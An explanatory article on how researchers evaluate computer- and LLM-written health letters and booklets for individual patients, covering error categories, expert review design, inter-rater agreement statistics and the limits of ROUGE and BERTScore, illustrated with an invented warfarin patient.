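# Evaluating systems that write individual health letters and booklets

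## What is being evaluated: letters and booklets written for one patient

Natural-language generation (NLG) is the production of written text by computer. Since the 1990s researchers have used it to write health information for one patient, such as a letter that explains a hospital stay or an asthma booklet that covers only the medicines the patient takes. The result is a tailored text, unlike the standard leaflet that a clinic gives to everybody. Early systems assembled these texts using rules and sentences written beforehand by people. Recent systems mostly use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to instructions.

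A hospital that wants to send these letters needs to know whether they are accurate and safe, whether they suit their recipients, and whether they help. Researchers have studied these questions in many ways, from asking specialists to mark errors to running randomised trials with hundreds of smokers. Their methods differ from those computer scientists use for translations or news summaries, mostly because of what the letters are and what they are for.

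### What goes in and what comes out

A system writes each letter from data about the patient, called the source record. Some early projects used a clinic's database, as with the GRASSIC asthma booklets. Others used a questionnaire, as with the STOP letters, which encouraged people to give up smoking and were based on four pages of multiple-choice answers about each smoker's habits and worries. LLM systems usually start from a document that a clinician wrote for other clinicians. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, used GPT-4 to produce plainer versions of hospital discharge letters for patients. At Essen University Hospital, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, started from the minutes of a meeting at which specialists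 choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's genetic changes. The minutes contain about 900 words of dense terminology, and the patient needs to know what the meeting recommended.

These letters and booklets serve different purposes. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Cawsey, Webber and Jones, 1997) lists several reasons to inform patients better: to reduce anxiety, let them share in decisions, change behaviour such as smoking, and help them keep to a treatment or manage a chronic illness. A letter after a hospital stay has the more basic purpose of explaining what happened and what to do next, because many patients go home without having understood either. Reiter and Osman, who worked on both the asthma booklets and the smoking letters, write in *Tailored Patient Information* that these systems usually aim to change what a patient does or how a patient feels.

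An invented patient will make the difficulties easier to see. Mrs Hill is 71 and is about to leave hospital. Her record contains five facts:

- She has an irregular heartbeat.
- She starts a new medicine, warfarin (a blood thinner), 5 mg each evening.
- She must stop taking aspirin.
- She needs a blood test in 7 days.
- She should seek help if her stools turn black.

The facts are connected. An irregular heartbeat can let clots form and cause a stroke. Warfarin makes a stroke less likely but bleeding more likely, and aspirin adds to the risk of bleeding. The blood test shows whether the warfarin dose is right, and black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut.

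Evaluators need terms for the different ways a letter to Mrs Hill can go wrong. If the letter never mentions the aspirin, that is an omission, because she needs to know about it and it is in the source record. If the letter says "You can stop warfarin after three months", that is a hallucination, because neither her record nor medical knowledge supports it. A sentence explaining that warfarin makes blood clot less easily is not in her record either, but it is correct and helps her, so it counts as an explanatory addition. A critical error is one that could harm her if the letter went out unchanged. A dose of 50 mg or the missing aspirin would be critical, but a clumsy sentence about the heartbeat would not.

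### Rules and language models

Cawsey and colleagues divide writing a text by computer into three stages: choosing and ordering the content, dividing it into sentences, and giving the sentences grammatical form. The simplest systems use a word processor's mail-merge function and automate only the choice of content. IF-THEN statements select a paragraph, and the program fills its gaps from a database. For Mrs Hill, a rule might select "Take [dose] of warfarin every [time of day]" if her list of new medicines contains warfarin, and the program would insert "5 mg" and "evening". PIGLIT, a 1990s system for people with diabetes, used templates like this. Its page on the drug bezafibrate combined general knowledge (the drug reduces some kinds of fat in the blood) with facts from the reader's own record (200 mg tablets, three times a day).

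A doctor can read every possible sentence before the first patient does, which makes evaluation easier. But if the rules can include or leave out each of twenty paragraphs, they allow 2<sup>20</sup> different letters, a little over a million, which is too many to read. Faults can appear when passages are combined. Cawsey and colleagues point out that if the program cuts a passage, a later "it" may refer to nothing. A rule may also be medically wrong, or may not cover a patient who takes two blood thinners. Still, a faulty rule produces the same fault from the same record every time, and a programmer who finds it can remove it for good.

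An LLM builds a text one word or piece of a word at a time rather than drawing on a stock of approved sentences. It chooses among likely continuations, often with an element of chance, so the same record can yield two different letters. The developer may write only a short prompt. Cork and Hopcroft (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, pasted each of 23 clinic letters into ChatGPT with a two-sentence command. They asked for easier language, "aimed at a UK-based patient with an average reading ability", a letter addressed to the patient, and a strictly formal tone. The command did not mention doses, dates or warning signs, and it left the choice of what to keep, explain or drop to the model.

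This freedom produces fluent letters, but also sentences that nobody asked for. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies of LLMs that write or simplify outpatient letters. In one of them, by Caterson and colleagues, the models added unrequested details to orthopaedic letters, some of them inaccurate, such as the date on which a plaster cast would come off. In another, Roberts and colleagues found that ChatGPT described every complication of cosmetic surgery as "rare", although wound infection follows 16% of breast reductions. It is hard to see how a list of checks written in advance would have included either error.

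The Essen group combined the two approaches. They first asked the model to complete a template included in its instructions, but in pilot runs the models altered headings, added unnecessary sections and left out mandatory ones. Pakull and colleagues then switched to a technique that prevents the model from producing anything outside a fixed format. This guarantees that the headings and standard passages are right, so the doctor has to review only the passages that the model wrote freely. However, those passages cover the patient's own findings and treatment, and no format can guarantee that they name the correct drug.

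### How researchers usually evaluate generated text

Researchers in natural language generation (NLG) were slow to adopt measurement. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who has worked on NLG since 1990, reviewed that year's main conference and found that none of its 25 papers tested a hypothesis quantitatively. Authors justified their systems by argument. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) describes how an evaluation routine then formed, most of which was in place by 2010.

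The oldest method compares the computer's text with a reference text that a person wrote for the same case. Scores such as BLEU, the standard for translation, and ROUGE, the standard for summaries, count the words and short sequences of words that the two texts share. The main alternative is human judgement. People rate each text on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5, for qualities such as fluency, or they compare several texts and rank them or vote for the best. The newest method is the LLM judge, a language model that grades text written by another system. It is cheap and needs no reference text.

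Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published at four large conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic scores. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers tested their LLM judge against human evaluators, so many papers now rely on a judge whose accuracy they have not checked for their task.

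Whichever method they choose, researchers typically run each system on a shared test set, a fixed collection of inputs that other groups also use, and report the average. This is a sensible way to decide which of two translation programs is better overall, because it is inexpensive, anyone with the same test set can repeat it, and an occasional bad sentence does little harm. But Mrs Hill's doctor needs to know whether this particular letter is right for her.

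### What is different about one patient's letter

Each letter is based on one patient's record, and its accuracy has to be judged against that record. "Take 5 mg of warfarin every evening" is correct in Mrs Hill's letter but might be dangerous in another patient's. Even an expert judge who sees only the letter can say only that it reads well and that 5 mg is a plausible dose. To say that it is accurate, the judge must compare it with the record. This comparison is not enough, however, because a good letter also contains explanations that are not in the record. Pakull and colleagues observe that the usual schemes for marking errors in summaries and clinical notes treat anything beyond the source document as an error. Under such a scheme, a letter loses marks for explaining what warfarin does. The record may also be wrong, in which case a letter that follows it faithfully repeats the mistake.

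Patient records are also confidential, which makes shared test sets scarce. The Essen group could use only minutes from patients who had given broad consent to research, and processed them on the hospital's own servers. Many researchers invent their cases instead. Sheldon and colleagues count five of the seven studies in their review as using hypothetical material and two as using real clinic letters, but one of those two, by Cork and Hopcroft, used fictional letters that consultants supplied in their normal writing style. Invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, so they make an easier test.

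Often there is no reference text either, because nobody writes such letters by hand. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2011) report in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* that the STOP team drew on three doctors, a nurse and a health psychologist. All five knew about smoking and informing patients, but none was an expert in writing tailored letters to smokers, because nobody did that job.

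Evaluators can ask experts to write letters for comparison. Reiter, Cawsey and colleagues did this early in the smoking project, as they report in *Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection*. They gave questionnaires from about ten real smokers to five experts, who wrote eleven letters. Two of the experts wrote to the same woman, who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day and had no plans to stop. One wrote an informal letter that suggested a walk or a hobby against stress and boredom, and urged her to stop for her own sake if her friends did not support her. The other worked out what her cigarettes cost in a week, a month and a year, discussed her cough and chest infections one by one, and raised the risk of cancer, which she had not mentioned as a worry. The researchers could derive plausible rules from any one expert's letters, but no consistent set of rules from all the letters together.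 A program that wrote exactly like the first expert would score badly against the second expert's letter, and the low score would not measure its quality.

When three of the five experts met to discuss their differences, they agreed on every point put to them, usually quickly. So a standard for these letters is possible, but constructing it takes experts' time. The Essen group had 47 patient letters written by an experienced oncologist, following a guideline that communication specialists, teachers of medicine and patient representatives had drawn up. That is an unusually good collection, but the group still warns that a score against it measures closeness to one house style. Three of the seven studies that Sheldon and colleagues reviewed had no human-written letter for comparison. Reiter adds a newer objection, that LLM texts are now sometimes better than what a person would have written,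 in which case closeness to the person's text no longer indicates quality.

Averages create a different problem, because one rare error can outweigh many good letters. If Mrs Hill's letter is scored by the share of her five facts that are correct, a letter with "50 mg" in place of "5 mg" scores four out of five, the same as a letter that gives her blood test date as one day too late. Reiter makes the same point about whole systems, arguing that a medical LLM is not acceptable if it gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1%.

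Such a system is also hard to detect. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a critical error, and errors occur independently. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year would send about 50 with critical errors, yet a test on 300 letters would have about a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a researcher has to check about 3,000 letters, each against its own record. The seven studies in the review by Sheldon and colleagues each used between 4 and 70 cases or letters. Tests of that size can expose a system that is often wrong, but they are unlikely to detect rare, serious errors.

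The harm done by an ill-chosen paragraph depends on the letter. Reiter and Osman reasoned that it makes a letter about smoking slightly less persuasive, which is tolerable if the letters work overall, but that bad advice about medicines is more serious. They also expected people to hold a computer to a stricter standard than a doctor, so a health service might withdraw the system after it gave bad advice to one patient among thousands. Their possible remedies, such as having a doctor or nurse read every letter first, all have drawbacks.

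### The text and its effect

Unlike a translation, a letter to a patient cannot be judged a success from the text alone, because it succeeds when the patient understands something, feels calmer, takes the right tablets or gives up smoking. Evaluators can judge the text itself by comparing it with the source record, medical knowledge or another text, which requires no patients. Or they can measure its effect by giving it to readers and observing what they then understand or do. Measuring an effect requires a comparator, which is whatever the other group in the study receives, such as a standard letter or no letter.

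A letter or booklet can be rated highly as a text and still have no effect on patients. The STOP letters were carefully tailored, but in a trial they worked no better than untailored letters. The GRASSIC booklets, which made only small local changes to a standard text, halved hospital admissions among people with severe asthma. Reiter cites a similar problem with chatbots that answer health questions. Bean and colleagues found that LLMs did well when the researchers gave them a medical scenario directly, but much worse when real people, who often describe their problems in a confused way, asked the questions.

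A text can have a measured benefit and still be flawed. Holderried and colleagues listed 72 things that patients should learn from three discharge letters, then compared how well readers understood them from the original letters and from GPT-4's versions. Five of the 72 were missing from GPT-4's versions. The researchers had examined completeness in an earlier study, so they excluded those five for both kinds of letter. That was reasonable for a study of comprehension, but it means that the measured gain covers only the information GPT-4 kept.

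Suppose Mrs Hill's letter leaves out the warning that black stools can be a sign of bleeding. She may still understand every word and rate the letter highly. A trial with a few hundred patients might not reveal the omission either, because perhaps none of them would bleed. A nurse with her record would notice it in a minute. But if the letter does include the warning, the nurse can't tell from reading it whether Mrs Hill will remember it three weeks later and call.

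## Review by medical experts

In an expert review, clinicians compare a few dozen letters with their source records, note errors such as a missing warning, and judge how serious each one is. The results depend on which letters the researchers choose, what they tell the reviewers and how the reviewers record their judgements, and studies differ widely on all three.

People without special training often rate the fluency of general text or choose the version they prefer. This works for a news summary, where readers' taste matters a lot and differences between raters average out if there are enough of them, but not for checking a dose. A lay rater would probably prefer a warm, well-phrased letter to Mrs Hill with the wrong dose of warfarin over a clumsy one with the right dose, and might not see how dangerous the mistake is even with her record to hand. Pakull and colleagues used only cancer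 specialists as reviewers, following good practice in evaluating machine translation, where careful evaluators also use experts.

### Choosing the letters

To learn how a system will do on a hospital's ordinary patients, researchers should draw cases at random. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with the 5,025 discharge summaries from June 2023 at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, and drew 50 at random from general medicine. GPT-4 turned each into a short text for the patient. The researchers chose this sample size because it was feasible.

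The Essen group chose difficult cases. Of its 25 patients, 20 had a treatment recommendation, compared with fewer than half of the 269 cases in the hospital's larger collection. The group favored these cases because their letters are longer and have more places where something can go wrong. Specialists find more errors per hour with such a sample, but its error rate does not apply to the hospital's usual mix of letters.

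Other groups write the cases themselves. *What's Going On With Me* (Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tübingen in Germany, started with a list of things a patient should learn and built three discharge letters around it. This gave the researchers a complete answer key, which real records lack. But the two doctors who wrote the letters also rated GPT-4's versions of them, and invented letters are tidier than real ones. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) used altered real records instead. A doctor at Ghent University Hospital changed the dates, laboratory values and some diagnoses in the records of 30 patients who had died, and GPT-4o summarised the altered letters for clinicians rather than patients. The researchers suspect that the rewriting removed the half-sentences and ambiguous references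 found in real notes, and they treat their results as an upper limit on the model's performance in practice.

Altering a record before giving it to a model can also cause errors. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 real cardiology summaries from two German general practices, whose doctors first removed anything that might identify a patient, including dates. GPT-4o presented some old diagnoses as current. One reviewer objected, "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". The researchers think the missing dates probably misled the model. If so, a hospital that uses complete records might see this error less often.

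Samples are usually small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* covers 89 studies in which medical professionals rated a model's answers. Most used 50 questions or fewer, and about 70% did not repeat their measurements, although a model can produce a good letter on one run and a bad one on the next. Eisinger and colleagues had GPT-4 write five versions of each letter to account for this variation, but as a result their 15 letters concern only three patients.

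### Who reviews, and what they know

The most common number of reviewers in those 89 studies was two. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, looked at 71 studies and found similarly small panels of five or fewer, usually clinicians from one specialty. With two reviewers per letter, researchers can measure agreement but cannot settle disagreements by majority. Rust and colleagues gave each text to three doctors. The Ghent group had 31 clinicians judge all 30 summaries, which reveals a great deal about the clinicians but is hard to repeat for every new model.

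Reviewers also need training to apply the same standard. The seven specialists in Essen attended an online session, received written definitions with worked examples, and practised on five letters that did not count towards the results. During the review, they used an on-screen decision tree to choose the right category for each error.

Blinding means hiding from the reviewers where a text came from. Pakull and colleagues compared two ways of instructing the same model and did not tell reviewers which one had produced each letter. They also showed each specialist each patient's case only once, because reading one version affects how a reviewer reads the next. Rust and colleagues took neither precaution. Their reviewers knew that a language model had written the texts and read both versions of each summary in turn. Knowing the source could raise or lower the ratings, because some doctors distrust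 machines and others are impressed that a machine can write at all.

Blinding is most informative when some of the texts come from doctors. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent information for targeted drug treatments. Blinded reviewers examined 70 pairs, each with one text by a model and one by a doctor. They found hallucinations in 19 of the model's texts and none of the doctors', and omissions in 6 of the model's texts and 14 of the doctors'. The difference in omissions may be due to chance, but the difference in hallucinations is too large for that. Without the doctors' texts, the six omissions would have looked like a weakness of the model, because readers could not have seen that doctors leave things out at least as often.

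### Scales and marked errors

The quickest way to record a judgement is a rating scale. On a Likert scale, reviewers read a statement such as "the text is correct" and choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Zaretsky and colleagues used a six-point scale from completely incorrect to completely correct. Six of the seven studies of clinic letters that Sheldon and colleagues reviewed used Likert scales.

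Expert ratings are informative. In Ghent, clinicians gave better overall marks to summaries with more correct content, and layout made no detectable difference. But reviewers use the same scale in different ways. The Essen specialists rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend a draft to a colleague. One scored 14% of their letters 6 or lower, and another scored 86% that low. They did not all read the same letters, but it is hard to believe the letters differed that much.

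Rating scales can also understate danger, as the cardiology study shows. Rust and colleagues gave GPT-4o either the whole summary at once or one section at a time. Doctors agreed or strongly agreed that the texts were correct in 85% of ratings for the whole-summary method and 80% for the section-by-section method. For "harmless", the figures were 83% and 88%. The researchers call these ratings high, but in 10 of the 60 ratings for the whole-summary method, a doctor did not agree that the text was harmless.

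The free-text comments are more useful than the percentages or the mean harmlessness score of 4.3 out of 5 because the hospital can use them to find specific problems to fix. Reviewers mentioned inaccurate information seven times, insensitive wording seven times and problems with medicines six times, including missing doses. Doses were missing only when the model received the whole summary at once.

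Reviewers can instead go through the letter paragraph by paragraph and mark every error. Pakull and colleagues chose this method because it resembles how a doctor corrects a draft. It takes longer, and reviewers do not always follow instructions. The Ghent clinicians were supposed to indicate the faulty passage whenever they judged an item wrong, but so many did not that the researchers could not analyse the explanations.

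### The Essen error scheme

Reviewers who mark errors need categories, and the Essen group found that existing ones did not fit letters to patients. Its own scheme has four types of error:

- A factual error contradicts the patient's record, as a wrong diagnosis does, or contradicts established medical knowledge.
- An omission is a missing detail of the patient's case, or a missing explanation that a lay reader needs.
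- Noise is unnecessary or misleading content, such as redundant details from the record or unrelated medical information.
- A language error is a fault of grammar, phrasing or style that leaves the facts intact but may make the letter harder to read or to trust.

For each error the reviewer also records a severity and a scope, which is either the source record or general medical knowledge (Pakull and colleagues call these internal and external). A minor error does not affect safety. A major error may mislead the patient about something important but is unlikely to cause harm. A critical error could harm the patient, and a single one makes the whole letter unacceptable. The group also calculated a weighted score, with one point for a minor error, two for a major one and three for a critical one. Three clumsy phrases therefore score the same as a tenfold overdose, so protecting patients depends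 on the rule about single critical errors.

Here is how a reviewer might classify four faults in a letter to Mrs Hill.

| Fault in the letter | Type | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 50 mg of warfarin each evening" | Factual | Source record | Critical |
| The date of the blood test appears, but no reason for the test | Omission | General medical knowledge | Major |
| A paragraph about warfarin for people with artificial heart valves | Noise | General medical knowledge | Minor |
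| "Your heart has a beat of irregular kind" | Language | Source record | Minor |

The first and last rows are easy to grade. The blood test is open to argument because grading its severity requires the reviewer to predict what the patient will do. A second reviewer might call the omission critical, reasoning that a patient who does not know the purpose of the test will skip it, and that her dose may then be too high without anyone noticing.

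The Essen reviewers check anything a letter adds to the record against medical knowledge. If the addition is true and helps the reader, such as a sentence telling Mrs Hill what warfarin does, it is an explanatory addition and is not marked as an error. A false addition is a factual error, and an irrelevant one is noise. Accepting explanatory additions is the main difference from schemes for other kinds of summary. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add to it. If both counted as errors, a system could get a perfect score by translating the record and explaining nothing.

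Another group used the same solution for summaries that patients receive after a hospital stay. The annotation rules in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) permit general medical knowledge and the kind of advice such summaries often contain.

The Essen definitions still don't fit one kind of error well. Suppose the letter includes "Your heart scan on Tuesday was normal", and the record mentions no scan. The sentence is a hallucination, but strictly it contradicts neither the record nor medical knowledge, and "noise" seems too mild a word for an invented test result. Reviewers would need explicit instructions to count invented facts about the patient as factual errors.

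### Measuring agreement

If two specialists read the same letter and mark different errors, the study's error rate depends on who happened to do the reading. Researchers therefore report how well their reviewers agree. The plain percentage of matching verdicts is misleading, because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

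A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The New York study shows why the correction for chance matters. Two resident doctors rated each summary, and they agreed on whether it deserved the top mark for accuracy in 48% of cases. Overall, 54% of the reviews gave the top mark. Two doctors giving top marks at random at that rate would both give one 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54) and both withhold it 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46), so they would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly −0.05, which means that knowing one doctor's verdict did not help to predict the other's. Zaretsky and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on accuracy was poor.

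Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most paragraphs if the errors they are looking for are rare, as critical errors usually are. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 paragraphs and each marks five critical errors, but only two of the marked paragraphs are the same. They agree on 94 paragraphs, the two that both marked and the 92 that neither marked. Chance agreement is already 90.5%, because both leave nearly everything unmarked, so kappa is only 0.37. If each had marked half of the paragraphs and they had agreed equally often, kappa would be 0.88.

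Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if most of their answers fall in one category, and this explains part of the Ghent result. On a typical question about content, 84% of the clinicians gave the same answer, yet the median kappa between pairs of clinicians over all the questions on content and layout was 0.36 (range 0.07 to 0.56). Some of the disagreement was real, however. Agreement was lowest on medicines. In one case, a patient's record listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and GPT-4o labelled it "unchanged". Some clinicians called that a hallucination and others did not. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to their own instructions, such as "show temporary medication", which the clinicians understood in different ways.

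Pakull and colleagues avoided the paradox by using Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement in a way that does not lower the score just because errors are rare. They obtained 0.72 for all errors and 0.94 for critical errors, and took the second figure as support for their critical error rate. That support is weaker than it looks, because a high AC1 mainly confirms that specialists agree about which paragraphs are harmless. The two imaginary reviewers above would get an AC1 of 0.93, even though they shared only two of their five critical errors.

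Agreement can also be measured with the F1 score, which usually leaves out the passages that neither reviewer marked. The imaginary pair would score 0.40. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.53 between radiologists who judged summaries written for patients, and attributes this moderate score to the subjectivity of the task.

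Evaluators must then decide how to handle disagreements between reviewers. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 142 studies, recommends planning for adjudication as part of the expert review. In Tübingen, the two doctors discussed doubtful sentences until they agreed. The Essen group held no such discussion and averaged the two reviewers' counts, so a critical error that only one specialist noticed counted as half an error. Averaging makes little sense for a wrong dose, because whether the dose is wrong is a matter of fact that a third person could check against the record.

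### Omissions and additions

Reviewers can find omissions more easily with a list of what the letter should contain. The Tübingen list had 72 items relevant to patient safety, 24 for each of three letters about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Half were facts to remember and half were the reasons behind them. For example, one patient should know that he must collect his urine for 24 hours and understand that this is to rule out a hormonal cause of his high blood pressure.

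Eisinger and colleagues classified each item by its status in at least three of GPT-4's five versions. Of these items, 56 were fully present, 5 were partly present and 11 were missing. No version contained everything from its source. Nine of the 11 missing items were reasons, and six were about preventing complications. In Mrs Hill's case, a letter with the same pattern would keep "stop taking aspirin" but leave out the explanation that taking aspirin and warfarin together makes bleeding more likely.

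The doctors also judged whether each sentence was medically correct, and found errors in 31 of 787. GPT-4 had added information to 204 of the sentences, and 22 of these were wrong (about 11%), against less than 2% of the rest. So the model made most of its mistakes in the explanations that lay readers need. This does not make the Essen rule wrong, but reviewers must check added explanations with particular care, and they cannot use the record to do so.

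The Tübingen doctors did not grade severity, so trivial and worrying errors count equally in the total of 31. One incorrect sentence gave the normal limit for a blood sugar measure as 6% instead of 5.7%. The researchers were more concerned about a letter in which GPT-4 reported that tests had found nothing wrong with the patient's pancreas. The ultrasound had shown only that there was no mass, so the patient might wrongly believe that doctors had ruled out other diseases.

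In New York, Zaretsky and colleagues collected 100 reviews, two for each of the 50 summaries. Of these, 54 gave the top mark for accuracy, nearly all the rest were in the favourable half of the scale, and only one rated a summary as more incorrect than correct. Yet 18 reviews raised a safety concern. Reviewers could raise one only if they had reported an inaccuracy, so a doctor who found a summary accurate but alarming could not record the concern.

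Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 concerned omissions and only 4 concerned hallucinations. One hallucination gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital when the record did not mention any. The researchers still worried more about hallucinations, arguing that patients can find omitted information in the original summary. This argument is reasonable for their own hospitals, where patients also receive separate instructions on what to do at home. It is much weaker for a letter like Mrs Hill's, which is supposed to contain those instructions. Someone who needs a plain version is also unlikely to find the missing information in the technical one.

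Both studies used the 2023 version of GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date. *Adversarial Evaluation* tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under deliberately difficult conditions and found few hallucinations. Omissions remain a concern, particularly of words that describe how severe a finding is or which part of the body it affects. The paper suggests an automatic rule that would send a summary to a human reviewer if such words are missing.

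### From 10% to 100% accurate

Sheldon and colleagues gathered the studies of outpatient clinic letters up to November 2025. In their seven studies, "information fidelity", or how well the letters preserved the right information, ranged from 10% to 100%. The range looks like a finding about language models, but the studies measured different things:

- Ali and colleagues had two clinicians score letters about skin cancer on a 10-point scale. The scores ran from 10% to 90%.
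- The 80% that Shahnam and colleagues report for letters to cancer patients is the share of reviews in which the reviewer agreed that nothing relevant was missing.
- Roberts and colleagues counted how many complications from professional checklists appeared in a letter about cosmetic surgery, and one model's result varied from 52% to 99% depending on the checklist.
- Farooq and colleagues scored letters from four scripted skin consultations. ChatGPT's letters reached about 93% and the doctors' own letters 59%.

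The 100% comes from Cork and Hopcroft, whose reviewers found no lost details and no hallucinations in 23 letters. That is a good result, but with so few letters the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

Sheldon and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard method in medicine for judging how far to trust a body of studies. They started every result at "low", because none of the studies was a randomised trial, and lowered each to "very low". They downgraded the evidence on information fidelity because of possible bias, inconsistent results, small samples and the use of hypothetical cases in four of the six studies that measured it.

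None of the seven studies assessed potential harm, not even from the invented dates for removing plaster casts. In the review by Yang, Ko and Woo, which was not limited to clinic letters, only 12 of 71 studies rated it. This gap is the strongest reason for grading the severity of errors, as the Essen group did. In that study, specialists found at least one critical error in 15 of 50 letters.

### Doctors as judges of what patients understand

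Many studies also ask clinicians whether a text is comprehensible or kind, but Yang, Ko and Woo regard clinicians as the wrong people to judge this. Doctors can recognise jargon, but they cannot read a letter the way someone who has never heard of an irregular heartbeat would. Reviewers in a study also have the record open and instructions to look for errors, unlike a busy clinician approving a draft between patients.

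The cardiology reviewers agreed in 88% of ratings that GPT-4o's texts were comprehensible for patients when the model had received the whole summary, and in 97% when it had worked section by section. Rust and colleagues caution that such ratings do not prove that patients find the texts easier. Some of the doctors' comments support this caution. One thought that the phrase "a small hole in your heart" would frighten people, although the condition is usually harmless. Another doubted that a patient with no medical background would understand the model's translations of technical terms.

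## Comparison with a human-written text, and readability formulas

Expert review is slow. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two advanced medical students marked every unsupported statement in short hospital summaries for patients, and each student took 12 to 18 minutes per summary. At that pace, one reviewer would need 200 to 300 hours for 1,000 letters, and would have to start again whenever the developers changed the prompt. A program can score 1,000 letters in minutes. Some automatic scores measure how closely a letter resembles a reference text, and others estimate how hard it is to read.

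### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, is also the most widely used in biomedicine, according to *A Survey for Biomedical Text Summarization* (2023). Chin-Yew Lin presented it in *ROUGE* (2004), and a large evaluation of summarisation systems used it the same year. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the computer's text shares with the reference text. Each word in the reference can match only once. The count gives three numbers:

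- Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the computer's text.
- Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference text.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

Suppose the reference for one line of Mrs Hill's letter is "Take 5 mg of warfarin once a day in the evening", which has 11 words. Here are the scores of three sentences that a computer might write instead.

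| Computer's sentence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 50 mg of warfarin once a day in the evening" | 10/11 | 10/11 | 0.91 | No, the dose is ten times too high |
| "Do not take 5 mg of warfarin once a day in the evening" | 11/13 | 11/11 | 0.92 | No, it reverses the instruction |
| "Each evening, swallow one 5 mg warfarin tablet" | 4/8 | 4/11 | 0.42 | Yes |

The overdose differs from the reference by one word, so it loses very little of its score. The safe paraphrase shares only "evening", "5", "mg" and "warfarin" with the reference, so it loses more than half. Versions of ROUGE that take word order into account also score the overdose higher. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives the overdose 0.80 and the paraphrase 0.12. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and gives 0.91 and 0.32.

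An omission can also have almost no effect on a ROUGE score. If a letter repeats a 300-word reference exactly but drops the sentence "Stop taking aspirin", its ROUGE-1 score is still 0.995.

These faults matter much less when researchers compare systems by their average scores over hundreds of news articles. Every system loses points for harmless rewording, so those losses largely cancel out. Many news articles also come with a journalist's summary, so references are plentiful. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), the ROUGE-L scores of different systems had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of relevance on one collection of articles, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. That is high enough to help researchers choose between systems.

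### Comparing the meanings of words

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) aim to score paraphrases more fairly than measures that count matching words. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the usual score for translations, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the same meaning as the reference.

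BERTScore uses BERT, a language model that turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, and words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. To calculate precision, it finds the most similar word in the reference for each word of the computer's text, and averages these similarities. To calculate recall, it does the same starting from the words of the reference. F1 combines the two as before. In Mrs Hill's letter, "swallow" doesn't count as a match under ROUGE-1, but BERTScore can pair it with "take" and count it as a partial match.

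Comparison with a human-written text works well for ranking whole systems. For 16 systems that translate German into English, Zhang and colleagues compared each system's average score with people's average judgement of it. The correlation was 0.97 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore.

BERTScore can misjudge single sentences. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared how people and BERTScore ranked 560 translated sentences by how closely they matched their references. In one reference, a lack of German keeps people out of the jobs market, but the computer's translation had "English" instead of "German". People ranked this translation 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore also missed the error in a translation that had "Tuesday" in place of "Monday". The researchers acknowledge that their score has difficulty detecting factual errors.

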